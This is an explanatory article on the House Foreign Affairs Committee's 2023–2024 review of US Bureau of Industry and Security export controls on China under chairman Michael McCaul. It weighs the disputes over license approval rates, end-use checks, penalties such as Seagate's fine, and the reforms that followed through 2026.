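# The House Foreign Affairs Committee's review of US export controls on China under Michael McCaul, 2023–2024

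## How US export controls work and why the committee opened a review

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which sensitive American goods companies may sell abroad and pursues companies that break the rules. In 2023 and 2024 the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees BIS, reviewed how the bureau had handled sales to China. The committee's new chairman, Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, concluded that BIS approved too many sales and did too little to enforce the rules. The bureau's leaders rejected that conclusion, and Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, thought McCaul was misreading the licensing figures.

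### The rules and the bureau

BIS controls exports of dual-use items, which are goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. The State Department controls weapons exports through its own munitions list. BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and sets out the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations.

An exporter first has to check whether its product is on the Commerce Control List. If it is, the exporter may need a license, depending on why the government controls the product (national security, nuclear nonproliferation, missile technology, crime control and a few other reasons) and where it is going. Everything else under BIS's jurisdiction is labeled EAR99 and usually ships without a license. The label means only that an item is not on the list, although BIS has described EAR99 items as "low-technology consumer goods".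 McCaul's staff pointed out in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's report that until October 2022 BIS had no controls on sales to China of graphics processors, the chips behind most AI systems.

License requirements also depend on the customer. The Entity List names foreign parties that act, or might well act, against US security or foreign policy interests. Exporters need a license to sell to a listed company, so the Senate Banking Committee (2026) overstated the rule when it described listed companies, in a letter about the bureau's staffing, as "banned from doing business with the United States". Each entry has its own review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", officials start out expecting to refuse a license, but for some large Chinese companies that presumption covers only part of what they buy. The intended use matters too, and many ordinary commercial items need a license if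 the exporter knows that they are for China's military.

US export controls also cover some goods made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item can need a US license if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. For example, a Taiwanese chipmaker that uses American machines may need a license to ship chips to a Chinese customer.

BIS's Export Administration office handles licensing. The departments of Defense, State and Energy can review any application, and BIS then approves it, denies it or returns it without action (for example, because it is incomplete or the sale needs no license). A separate BIS office, Export Enforcement, inspects, investigates and seeks penalties. Kevin Wolf, who ran Export Administration under Barack Obama, called this pairing almost unique in the world in *Kevin Wolf Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability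 Subcommittee* (2023). In fiscal 2024 the licensing side had about $35 million and the enforcement side about $55 million, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025).

Semiconductors are central to the dispute because few products are as useful for both civilian and military purposes. McCaul's staff cited press reports of American chip technology in China's hypersonic missile program, and of Intel and Nvidia chips in its top nuclear-weapons laboratory. In 2023, they also judged that China could not make advanced chips without tools and know-how from a small group of democracies, so those governments could hold China back by acting together. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which makes civilian technology available to the armed forces, weakens any assurance that a buyer is purely commercial.

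In October 2022 BIS imposed broad controls on advanced chips, the machines that make them, and supercomputers. Wolf stressed that these controls were unusual. Most controls since the Cold War had covered items with a fairly direct link to weapons, and the United States had drawn up the lists with other countries. This time the United States acted alone, singled out China, and restricted goods that were essentially commercial.

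### From a promise to a report

On October 3, 2022, a month before the midterm elections, McCaul told an Atlantic Council event that if he became chairman he would spend 90 days examining the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), "because they've never had any real oversight." Export Compliance Daily, in *House Foreign Affairs to Initiate Oversight Review of BIS*, reported that he wanted to look at the bureau's progress in restricting emerging and foundational technologies, as the Export Control Reform Act required, and at whether export controls should move to another agency.

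After Republicans won the House, McCaul (2023) wrote to Gina Raimondo, Joe Biden's Commerce secretary, on January 13, 2023, reissuing six earlier requests. He gave her two weeks and raised the possibility of compelling the documents, a power he had lacked in the minority. A table at the end of the letter listed what BIS had sent so far. Three companies appear in it repeatedly: Huawei, the telecoms firm; SMIC, China's leading chipmaker; and Honor, a phone business that Huawei had sold.

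| Date of request | What McCaul wanted | What BIS had sent by January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| November 9, 2020 | Licensing data, with regular updates | One batch in May 2021, on Huawei and SMIC only |
| March 18, 2021 | All license decisions for SMIC | Nothing |
| August 6, 2021 | Honor's addition to the Entity List, a written reply and a briefing | A letter of just over one page; no briefing |
| March 17, 2022 | Monthly SMIC license decisions, news of talks with allies, and an account of BIS's capacity to police the foreign direct product rule | A two-page letter; no licensing data |
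| July 24, 2022 | Answers to written questions after a hearing | Nothing |
| November 1, 2022 | Documents on the October 2022 chip rules, end-use checks and "is informed" letters (notices telling a company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of sale) | A two-page letter and 13 "is informed" letters |

The oldest request went to Wilbur Ross, Donald Trump's Commerce secretary, so the quarrel began under a Republican president, though most of the delay came under Biden. In the table, McCaul summarized the request as licensing data for all Chinese companies on the Entity List, but his original letter asked for much more. It sought quarterly data on every application under four sets of rules, not only those involving China, with the applicant, item, buyer, value and decision. It also asked for the results of site inspections and a yearly strategic plan. An agency could reasonably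 need time for that, but it is harder to defend taking six months to produce data on two companies and then producing nothing for about twenty months.

McCaul's claim that BIS had failed a legal duty rested on one clause of ECRA. Under that clause, information that the government obtains under the export regulations "shall be made available" to a congressional committee with jurisdiction when its chairman or ranking minority member asks for it. In a footnote, McCaul attributed the clause to a related law on foreign investment, which Congress passed in the same package. Congress had put a very similar provision into the previous export control statute in 1981. The clause as worded covers license records but does not obviously cover a briefing about Honor or answers to policy questions, so McCaul's claim is strongest where he had asked for licensing data.

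The clause gives a committee access to the data, but publishing it also requires a finding about the national interest. The issue came up almost immediately, when McCaul wanted to release some of the totals from a second batch of data, which BIS had delivered on January 31, four days late.

He did so on February 28, 2023, at the review's first hearing, *Combating the Generational Challenge of CCP [Chinese Communist Party] Aggression* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023). The witnesses were Alan Estevez, the under secretary who ran BIS, Daniel Kritenbrink of the State Department, Scott Nathan of the US International Development Finance Corporation, and Michael Schiffer of the foreign aid agency USAID. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Estevez told the members BIS was "doing everything" to keep American technology from China's military. Meeks let the release go ahead but warned that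 the totals could mislead without context, and asked BIS for an explanatory document to go with them.

Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, then took up the subject in his Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee, which held a hearing on May 11 titled *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part I*. Four outside witnesses testified: Wolf; Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS; Steve Coonen, a former Pentagon export control official; and Giovanna Cinelli, a trade lawyer. The subcommittee had not invited BIS, according to *House Panel Whips BIS Mule* in the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter.

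McCaul published the report on December 7, 2023, nearly eleven months after the January letter that began the "90-day" review. On December 12, the heads of the bureau's two halves, Thea Kendler of Export Administration and Matthew Axelrod of Export Enforcement, appeared at the House Foreign Affairs Committee's hearing *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part II*. The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *House Panel Grills BIS Leaders* suggests that much of the session concerned a separate matter, a deal to remove a forensic institute of China's Ministry of Public Security from the Entity List. The next day the full committee unanimously approved several bills based on the report, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Control Reforms Sought by Key Lawmaker*. Estevez returned on March 21, 2024, with Jose Fernandez, an under secretary of state, for the committee's hearing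 *Countering China on the World Stage*.

### How the staff built their case

The committee's Republican majority staff prepared the report, and its conclusions are McCaul's. The law firm Mayer Brown's *House Foreign Affairs Committee Chairman Releases Report on 90-Day Review of BIS* (2024) reminded clients that the report does not bind the administration. The staff drew on interviews with current and former officials, most of them unnamed, and on BIS statistics, newspaper reports, and written answers that Nikakhtar and Cinelli supplied after the May hearing.

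The staff relied most on Coonen, who had spent nearly 14 years at the Defense Technology Security Administration, the Pentagon office that deals with technology exports. At least sixteen of the endnotes cite one essay of his, *Willful Blindness*, which came out the day before he testified. Seven in a row support the passage arguing for refusing China every item on the control list for national security reasons. The essay supplies the approval rates and the argument that refusal would cost the American economy almost nothing. The staff then cite Coonen and Nikakhtar as recommending the refusal. Some of Coonen's numbers are government statistics, so relying on him doesn't make them wrong. But much of the evidence, as well as the remedy, came from one man who had resigned in protest.

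The staff gave Wolf much less space. His testimony was the fullest defense of the licensing system that the committee heard before December, but they did not engage with it. They mentioned him once, citing his guess about Russian vetoes in an international control body.

The report makes a one-sided case against BIS, and its reliability varies. Readers can check the regulations it quotes and the BIS figures it prints. But some of its most serious charges, such as the claim that BIS officials "routinely ignore" other departments' advice on whether an item needs controls, rest on what unnamed people told the committee's staff.

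McCaul concluded that the bureau's structure and policies "no longer work" and that it needed major reform so that export promotion would not undercut national security. He also concluded that the controls needed to be tightened immediately to "limit, and ideally stop" the loss of sensitive technology to China.

### Whether export controls belong in the Commerce Department

In the January letter, McCaul had written that a principal objective was to determine whether Commerce should keep running export controls. Jim Banks and two fellow Republicans had already introduced a bill on October 28, 2022, to move licensing to Coonen's old office at the Pentagon. Morgan Lewis' *Congress Considers Legislation to Shift Export Control Jurisdiction* (2022) lists their reasons, including that BIS could not manage "its conflicting missions" of protecting security and encouraging trade. The bill would also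 have moved 20 percent of the existing funding to the Pentagon and barred Commerce's senior executives from transferring there. It lapsed when that Congress ended, but C4ISRNET reported that McCaul's staff were still considering a transfer in early 2023.

The case for moving the bureau out of the Commerce Department is mostly about culture. Supporters argue that because the department exists to help American companies sell things, an agency inside it will come to see applicants as customers. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser under Trump, said that BIS "has struggled to reconcile" promoting exports and controlling them. Coonen told Mast's subcommittee that it took "a business-first view of applications". Nikakhtar wanted "a complete culture shift on the licensing side". But according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee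 Hears* (2023), she also described a bureau split between pro-business licensing officials and enforcement officials who took a harder line on security. That split makes it harder to blame the department, since the enforcement officials also work for Commerce and do not seem to have softened their position.

Wolf defended the process by telling the subcommittee that BIS cannot issue a license on its own. If another department disagrees with a decision, it can appeal first to a panel of assistant secretaries, then to the cabinet, and in principle to the president. Defense, State and Energy have therefore either agreed to each license BIS issues or chosen not to fight it. Wolf thought this protected against capture, since the other agencies could resist outside pressure on any one of them, and he opposed giving any single agency a veto. McCaul's staff argued that appeals are rare because a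 BIS official decides most disputes at the first level and the other departments have only five days to object, which the staff considered too short for a complicated case. The number of appeals can't settle this disagreement, because it would be low under either account.

Wolf's other point is harder to rebut. He argued that officials apply written licensing policies, so a lawmaker who dislikes the outcome should change the policy. The report gives an example. For items under national security controls, the regulations set a "general policy of approval" when the Chinese buyer claims to be civilian. Moving licensing to the Pentagon would leave that rule in place, and Commerce could tighten it without such a move.

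It is also unclear how much tougher the Pentagon would be. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS 'Completely Failing' to Stop Sensitive Tech Exports to China* (2023) reports that Coonen resigned in 2021 to protest "willful blindness" at BIS. But the author's note to an article by Coonen in *U.S. Technologies and the Emboldening of China* attributes the resignation to the Defense Department's own "repeated failures" to defend national security in technology transfers. The two reasons could both be true, but if the note is right, the office that Banks wanted to put in charge had the same weakness as BIS.

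McCaul did not press the idea of moving the bureau out of Commerce. The report's appendix lists fifteen problems with a remedy for each, and the move is not among the remedies. BIS was still part of Commerce in 2026, and House Republicans had turned to constraining it there. In April, Ann Wagner of Missouri introduced a bill to let other agencies propose Entity List changes without going through BIS, according to Inside Trade's *House bill would allow agencies to sidestep BIS* (2026). In June, McCaul, who was no longer chairman, drafted an amendment, which the House Rules Committee (2026) posted. The amendment would leave licensing with BIS and require the commerce secretary to publish the standards that its officers should apply under a presumption of denial.

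## Who gets a license: the dispute over approvals

McCaul's staff alleged that BIS overrode other departments' objections to sales and approved almost everything Chinese companies wanted to buy. The committee's own figures show few overrides. Whether BIS approved too much is harder to judge, because the approval rate depends heavily on what one counts.

### How an application moves through the government

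Officials at BIS and the departments of Defense, State and Energy review the item, the buyer, any middlemen and the stated use, and can have someone check on the buyer before they decide. They refuse the license if they see evidence of a substantial risk that the buyer will divert the item. *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2023) puts the average review time in 2022 at about 90 days for China and 43 days for other destinations.

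If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, a panel of career officials from Commerce and the other three departments. The members advise the chair, a BIS employee, who decides alone except on commercial communications satellites and technology for the hottest parts of jet engines, where the members vote. A department that loses has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where assistant secretaries from the same departments, joined by the intelligence agencies, decide by majority vote. A department that loses there has another five days to appeal to a cabinet-level board, chaired by the commerce secretary, which also votes.

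The House Foreign Affairs Committee's report includes three years of BIS statistics on the Operating Committee:

| Fiscal year | Cases sent to the Operating Committee | Decisions without agreement | Decisions against the majority | Appeals to the next board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 336 | 112 | 18 | 17 |
| 2018 | 326 | 121 | 19 | 26 |
| 2019 | 380 | 179 | 23 | 18 |

McCaul's staff stressed that decisions made without agreement rose by 60 percent in two years. They suspected that when the chair sided with one department against the other three, that department was Commerce, and they wrote that Commerce "may be abusing its position". But as disagreements became more common, the share that the chair decided against the majority fell from 16 percent to 13 percent. The figures also don't show whether the chair overrode the majority to approve a sale or to block one, or how many of the cases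 involved China. The staff's suspicion fits better with the rise in the share of disputed applications that the chair approved, from 59 percent in 2017 to 69 percent in 2019.

BIS processed more than 41,000 applications in fiscal 2021, and less than 1 percent of them reached the Operating Committee. At that volume, 23 overrides a year would be about one in every 1,800 applications. Those few could be the ones that matter most. But when the chair overruled three departments, they could appeal to a board where each of them had a vote. In 2019 they let at least five such decisions stand, either because they didn't have time to appeal or because they weren't interested in doing so.

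The staff had a stronger complaint about sales that never reach this process. BIS decides whether an item is on the Commerce Control List, and other departments cannot appeal a classification they think is wrong. If BIS decides that an item needs no license, Defense may never hear of the sale. The staff also cited a Congressional Research Service figure that nearly 98 percent of the control-list items sent to China in 2020 went without a license. The rules exempt many listed items, depending on the destination or the type of sale. The figure suggests that the departments reviewed very little of this trade, but it can't show that licensing officers were lenient, because these sales involved no license applications.

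### Counting the approvals

The committee's best-known figures concern companies on the Entity List. Between November 2020 and April 2021, a period that began under Trump, BIS approved licenses worth $60 billion for sales to Huawei and $40 billion for sales to SMIC. The committee's *BIS Licensing Data Report Breakdown for PRC Companies on the Entity List* covers 242 applications involving Chinese companies on the list for the first quarter of 2022. BIS approved 192 of them, worth more than $23 billion, denied 19 and returned 31 without action.

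McCaul emphasized that BIS had denied only 8 percent of license applications. It had approved 79 percent, or 91 percent excluding returned applications. Returned applications are hard to classify because some are failures and others are for sales that can go ahead without a license.

BIS replied in March 2023 with the explanatory document that Meeks had asked for, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023). It made several points:

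- Exporters can read the review policy for each listed company, so they mostly apply for sales that are likely to pass.
- The approved licenses were mainly for EAR99 goods and other items that posed no significant security concern.
- A listed company may be only a middleman and never receive the goods.
- A license usually lasts four years, and its value is the exporter's estimate for the whole period. Many exporters never use the full amount.

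The last of these points is the strongest objection to the dollar totals, and the staff's own report supports it. The staff wrote that China received $1.5 billion of controlled goods under license in 2021, about 1 percent of all American exports to the country. BIS later disclosed that it had approved $222 billion in licenses involving listed Chinese companies that same year. The two figures don't cover the same goods, since much of the $222 billion was for foreign-made products or items that are not on the control list. Still, the staff used the large approval totals to show how much technology BIS was letting through, and the small figure to argue that cutting off controlled sales would cost America almost nothing. Readers who see only the approval totals will badly overestimate how much American companies shipped.

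BIS's claim that the goods were mostly harmless is harder to check, because it gave examples instead of a breakdown. *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls*, a longer defense BIS published in July 2024, cited exercise equipment, office furniture and touchscreen sensors for Huawei. For Sichuan University, another listed party, it cited components for treating tumors and infectious diseases at the university's hospital. BIS chose these examples itself and would naturally have chosen innocent ones. McCaul's staff answered that EAR99 was the category BIS denied most often for listed companies in early 2022, and took this as a sign that such goods can be sensitive. But if most applications were for EAR99 goods, that category would probably lead the denials as well as the approvals.

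The 2024 document better explains why the totals grew so fast. BIS handled five applications involving listed Chinese companies in 2018 and 1,751 in 2021. Over six years the number of Chinese names on the list rose from 218 to 787, and the additions included Huawei and SMIC, which buy enormous quantities of parts. In August 2020 BIS also extended its rules to foreign-made goods for Huawei. An American company now needed a license to sell test equipment to a foreign factory if it knew the factory would use it on parts for Huawei, even though Huawei would never receive the equipment. Tighter rules therefore produced many of the approvals McCaul was complaining about.

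For 2018 through 2023, BIS reported 3,934 applications involving listed Chinese companies. It approved 2,641 of them, or 67 percent, but only 38 percent by value ($335 billion of $880 billion). The applications it did not approve were much larger, averaging about $420 million each, compared with $127 million for those it approved.

The 38 percent figure makes BIS look stricter than it may have been. The $545 billion that it did not approve includes denials, revoked licenses and returned applications, which exporters can fix and file again. BIS had also just explained that the dollar values are loose estimates covering four years, so the $545 billion is no better a measure of what BIS stopped than the $335 billion is of what China received.

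Kendler had told the committee in December 2023 that BIS and the other departments reviewed 5,064 applications for China in 2022, including those for companies not on the Entity List, and denied or returned about 26 percent. She argued that this rate understated how strict the system was, because American companies don't waste time on applications they expect to fail. Applications for China fell by 26 percent between 2021 and 2022.

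CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, examined what outsiders can learn from such data. It calculated that BIS approved about 92 percent of applications to send goods, software and technology to China in fiscal 2018 through 2022, excluding returned applications, or 73 percent including them. It also agreed with BIS that exporters screen themselves. For comparison, the State Department denied 0.7 percent of applications for weapons exports in fiscal 2021, and few people would conclude from this that it licenses them carelessly.

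The most important gap CSET identified is that BIS does not break down its published licensing decisions by how sensitive the items are, so an approval for a desk counts the same as one for a machine tool. CSET asserted that BIS rarely approves the most sensitive items, such as those controlled for national security reasons. McCaul's staff, following Coonen, put the approval rate for technology controlled for those reasons at more than 95 percent as of August 2021. These claims contradict each other, and the published data don't show which is right.

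The approval rate therefore doesn't show whether BIS was too lenient. If exporters apply mainly for sales that the written policy allows, we would expect a high rate whether the policy is sensible or reckless. The figures do show that putting a Chinese company on the Entity List did not cut it off from American suppliers. BIS never claimed that it did, and called the list a regulatory tool and "not a blacklist".

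### What the committee wanted instead

McCaul's staff wanted the Operating Committee to decide every case by majority vote. This would have changed at most 60 decisions over the three years in the table, and fewer if the departments won any of their appeals. Coonen also wanted to treat a two-to-two tie as a refusal, so that any two departments could block a sale. That would probably have had a larger effect, though BIS's statistics don't include the number of ties.

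The argument over the "presumption of denial" matters more. Neither ECRA nor the export regulations define the phrase, and the staff described a case in which that omission seems to have decided the outcome. An exporter wanted to send controlled technology to a company that BIS had listed for its part in the repression in Xinjiang. Commerce and Defense argued for approval because the sale was unrelated to the reason for the listing. State objected and lost. The staff's account is anonymous and does not identify the company or the technology, but it shows how far officials can stretch an undefined presumption, and that Defense does not always take the strict side.

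The staff proposed that a "presumption of denial" should mean that BIS will refuse a license "essentially in every instance", whatever the item, and that it should cover everything American companies sell to anyone on the Entity List. That would have been a major change for Huawei and SMIC, whose special policies, dating from 2019 and 2020, allowed case-by-case review of many goods. Because no presumption of denial applied to much of what the two companies bought, the $100 billion in approvals for them is poor evidence that BIS was ignoring one.

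BIS objected that export controls "are not export bans". Under the staff's definition, it would have had to refuse licenses to sell Huawei office furniture as well as chips. It would also have lost information, because the government learns from applications what listed companies are trying to buy and from whom, and exporters who are certain of refusal have little reason to apply. These are good arguments against refusing everything, but not against having a definition. BIS could have written down when officials may set the presumption aside, and doing so would not have banned anything.

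The staff's most sweeping proposal was a policy of denial for all buyers in China, covering every item that BIS controls for national security reasons. BIS answered that refusing a sale achieves little when the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere, and that Congress has required the government to consider foreign suppliers since 1969. Kendler repeated a former BIS chief's comparison of unilateral controls to "damming half the river". The staff partly conceded the point, noting that even when allies agree to control the same items, each government sets its own licensing policy, so another country can approve a sale that Washington has refused. They wanted the United States to negotiate common rules with its allies, but they did not propose delaying the policy of denial until those rules were agreed.

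Businesses were still making the same argument in 2026. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (Khalid, 2026) reports on a survey by the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China. Among firms facing long delays, 82 percent said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. Those firms want their licenses, so the figure probably overstates how easily China could replace them as suppliers. It also covers whatever goods they were selling, which may be easier to find elsewhere than items on the national security list.

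Congress had still not defined the presumption of denial by June 2026. Like McCaul's amendment, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that month would require published standards, and it would give the Commerce Department 90 days to comply (O'Kane, 2026, *Licence Enhancement Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee*). The bill is milder than what McCaul's staff had wanted because it would let Commerce choose the standards.

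Licensing practice had changed more than the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, which Trump's appointees issued, accused the Biden administration of "rubber-stamping" applications. It counted more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List under Biden, most of them for Huawei and SMIC, and only 16 new ones between April and December 2025. At the Biden-era pace, BIS would have granted nearly 400 in those nine months. BIS left out the first quarter of 2025 and did not disclose how many applications it had received, so approval rates cannot be compared. Even so, BIS came close to the near-total refusal that the staff had asked for with these companies, without a new definition or a new law.

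### A police institute comes off the list

Much of the December 2023 hearing concerned a deal over China's Institute of Forensic Science. BIS had listed the institute in May 2020 for complicity in abuses against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The government later removed it from the list in return for China's help in stopping the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl.

Mast warned Kendler, "Don't try to bullshit a bullshitter," according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter. She replied that the listing had been "inhibiting the counter narcotics action that we thought was necessary." Axelrod, a former drug prosecutor, told the members that some removals depend on whether the institution has changed its behavior, but this one had more to do with other factors. China had treated the listing as an obstacle to any agreement, and drug overdoses were killing about 100,000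 Americans a year.

In the exchanges the newsletter reported, neither official argued that the institute had reformed. They argued that the deal was worth it, which depends on what China then did about the chemicals. But the episode is weak evidence for McCaul's main charge, that BIS puts business first, because the motive was drug policy and the Justice and Homeland Security departments had sought the deal. BIS also could not have acted alone, because removing a name from the list takes a unanimous vote of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, while adding one takes only a majority.

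### Yearly reports to Congress

After McCaul's long struggle to get licensing data, his staff recommended that Congress require regular reports on listed companies. Congress did so in the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), which Trump signed on August 19, 2025. The law covers companies in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, that are on the Entity List or a separate BIS list of military end users. Each year the commerce secretary must send the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee a record of every application to supply these companies, with the applicant, item, buyer, estimated value and decision. The secretary must also report the date, place and result of inspections.

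The law firm Akin's *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress* (2025) notes that committees could already request all of this information. Under the new law, they no longer have to ask. The public gains much less, because everything except the aggregate statistics stays confidential under the same national-interest rule as before. Exporters still worried about leaks, and one lawyer told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that suing after a leak would not repair the damage to a company's reputation.

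The first report was due by August 19, 2026. As of early December, neither BIS nor the two committees appeared to have published any statistics from it or announced its arrival. BIS may have delivered it privately. The duty to report is also "subject to the availability of appropriations", which gives the department a possible excuse for delay. The annual report with the count of 16 licenses is a separate document that an older part of ECRA requires, and it does not list individual applications.

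On November 19, 2026, Mast, by then chairman of the full committee, used the same power McCaul had used in 2023 to release licensing records for AI chips from Nvidia and AMD. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) called this the most detailed public disclosure in ECRA's history. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) listed 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

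All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The 2025 law does not cover that list, so a yearly report could leave out sales like these. The records also have the limitation that BIS described in 2023. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) noted that the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped", so they do not show how many of the chips reached China.

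## How violations are found and punished: inspections, fines and staff

Once BIS grants a license, it relies on inspections to check whether the goods reached the right buyer and stayed there. McCaul's staff argued that China had made those inspections nearly useless, and that American companies caught breaking the rules received light penalties.

### Inspections in China

An end-use check is a visit by US officials, either before BIS issues a license or after the goods arrive. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), written by Democratic staff under Richard Blumenthal, officers find out whether the buyer is what it claims to be and whether it has kept, used up or passed on the item. They rate each check favorable, unfavorable or unverified. After an unfavorable check, BIS puts the buyer on a watch list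 for future applications and sends agents to ask the American exporter what it knew.

In China, these visits take place under a classified 2004 agreement between the two governments. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's staff reported that US officials there must request a check within 180 days of shipment, whereas in other countries they can conduct one up to five years after shipment. China must also consent to each visit. The staff obtained data showing that more than 100 days could pass between a request and an inspection, which gives a buyer time to bring back a diverted machine before inspectors arrive. They thought checks should ideally happen within 24 hours.

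Between 2016 and 2021, American officers carried out an average of 55 checks a year in China, against roughly 4,000 active licenses. The staff concluded that BIS had probably verified less than 1.5 percent of licenses. The true share may have been lower. BIS approved about 3,700 applications for China in 2022 alone, and licenses last four years, so 4,000 looks more like one year's approvals than all the licenses in force. The staff also wrote that the agreement allows one full-time officer in China, but on the same page they credited the checks to two. BIS has a separate post in Hong Kong, which might explain the second officer, but the staff didn't mention it.

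The committee staff's most alarming example of a missed diversion involved Intel and Nvidia chips that ended up in China's top nuclear-weapons laboratory. The staff cited a Wall Street Journal article, which reported that a state-owned institute had imported the chips from the United States decades after Washington banned such sales. More inspections might not have prevented this, because before October 2022 many American chips could go to ordinary Chinese buyers without a license, and an officer checking a list of license holders would have had little reason to visit those buyers.

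Axelrod (2023) told the committee that BIS had already found a way to make China cooperate with its checks. Under a policy he issued on October 7, 2022, a foreign government has 60 days to allow a requested check on a company. If it doesn't, BIS may put the company on its Unverified List, which names firms whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm. If another 60 days pass without a successful check, BIS may put the company on the Entity List. China allowed no checks in the two years before the policy. In fiscal 2023, the first year of the policy, BIS completed over 130, a record.

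The staff's passage on end-use checks left out this policy, which was fourteen months old when McCaul published the report, and their figures stopped at 2021. But the 130 checks are less impressive than they sound, because BIS was clearing a backlog of more than two years. Spread over the whole period, they come to fewer than 50 a year, below the average the staff had complained about. China also dropped its pandemic restrictions in December 2022, so the threat of listing may not be the only reason the checks went ahead.

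The number of checks measures how much access BIS has, not how much diversion there is. A favorable check shows only that the officer found nothing wrong that day. Officers rate about a quarter of checks worldwide unfavorable or unverified, but BIS aims its checks at suspected diversion, so that share is not the diversion rate among buyers in general. Axelrod gave the number of checks in China but not their results. A later figure, over 1,400 checks in 60 countries in fiscal 2024, comes from an amendment that the House Rules Committee posted in June 2026, and it does not separate out China.

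The policy also works only if China believes that BIS will list companies. By July 2026, BIS had added nothing to the Entity List for eight months, according to Legis1, a service that tracks Congress. Critics in both parties thought trade diplomacy with Beijing had taken priority over enforcement. Chinese officials would therefore have had less to fear from refusing an inspection than in 2022.

### The Seagate fine

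After the August 2020 rule on foreign-made goods for Huawei, two of the three major makers of hard disk drives stopped selling to the company and said so publicly. The third, Seagate, said in September that it did not think it needed a license. It kept selling, became Huawei's only supplier of hard disk drives, and shipped millions of them.

In October 2021 the Senate Commerce Committee alleged in a report that these sales were illegal. Seagate disclosed in August 2022 that BIS had sent it a proposed charging letter, and in April 2023 BIS fined the company $300 million, payable at $15 million a quarter over five years. The illegal sales totaled more than $1 billion.

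McCaul's staff thought the Seagate case was too slow and the penalty too small. Seagate had publicly announced what it was doing, so BIS hardly needed to discover the violation, yet the case took two years and seven months. Some people the staff consulted feared that companies would learn to break the rules, risk getting caught and then bargain the penalty down. Others blamed the delays on the complexity of the new rules.

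Axelrod pointed out that this was the largest standalone administrative penalty in BIS's history, and the first under the Huawei rule. Seagate had to admit what it had done, because in June 2022 BIS had stopped letting companies settle without an admission. It also accepted a suspended five-year export ban, which BIS can activate if the company breaks key terms of the settlement.

Comparing the fine with Seagate's sales makes it look more lenient than it was. Seagate still gained from the sales after the fine only if it made more than about 30 cents of profit on each dollar of drives, which would be a very good margin for hardware. But a fine that merely cancels the profit deters only companies that expect to get caught. By law, BIS could have fined Seagate up to twice the value of the illegal sales, or over $2 billion.

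BIS imposed the maximum fine in February 2026, when Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, agreed to pay $252 million for illegal exports to a company on the Entity List. David Peters (2026), who now holds Axelrod's old job, described the settlement to a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee that month. The maximum is twice the value of the exports, which implies they were worth about $126 million. Seagate paid only about 30 cents for every dollar of illegal sales, so the staff were right that BIS had settled for little in that case.

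Peters still asked Congress for tougher penalties. He noted that BIS can fine a company up to about $374,000 or twice the value of the sale, whichever is greater, while the law on weapons exports allows about $1.2 million per transaction. On his figures, copying the weapons law would raise the maximum fine only for sales worth less than about $600,000, because BIS can already fine companies more than $1.2 million for larger ones.

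### Synopsys and the test for a crime

The staff's other example of slow enforcement was Synopsys, the largest supplier of software for designing chips. In April 2022, the Taipei Times carried a report that the Commerce Department was investigating the company. Unnamed sources described allegations that Synopsys, working with affiliates in China, had given chip designs and software to Huawei's chip unit for production at SMIC. Twenty months later, McCaul's staff saw no sign of action. By December 2026, BIS still did not appear to have announced a penalty or cleared the company. This is weak evidence of neglect, since an investigation that found no violation might also end without an announcement.

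Cadence Design Systems, a rival of Synopsys, agreed to pay a $95 million penalty for illegally exporting chip design tools to Chinese parties on the Entity List, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025). The bureau reported that the company's agreement with the Justice Department included $45 million in forfeitures. Cadence also pleaded guilty to conspiracy over exports to a Chinese military university, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explained in *US Software and Semiconductor Company Resolves Criminal and Civil Export Control Enforcement*.

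The guilty plea is relevant to another of the staff's complaints, that export crimes are too hard to prove. Prosecutors must show "willfulness", which broadly means that the exporter knew the conduct was illegal. The staff called this standard "nearly insurmountable" and wanted Congress to write a new one, but they proposed no wording and gave no count of the cases that had failed under the old one. When prosecutors can't meet the standard, the government has to rely on civil penalties, which BIS can impose even for an accidental violation.

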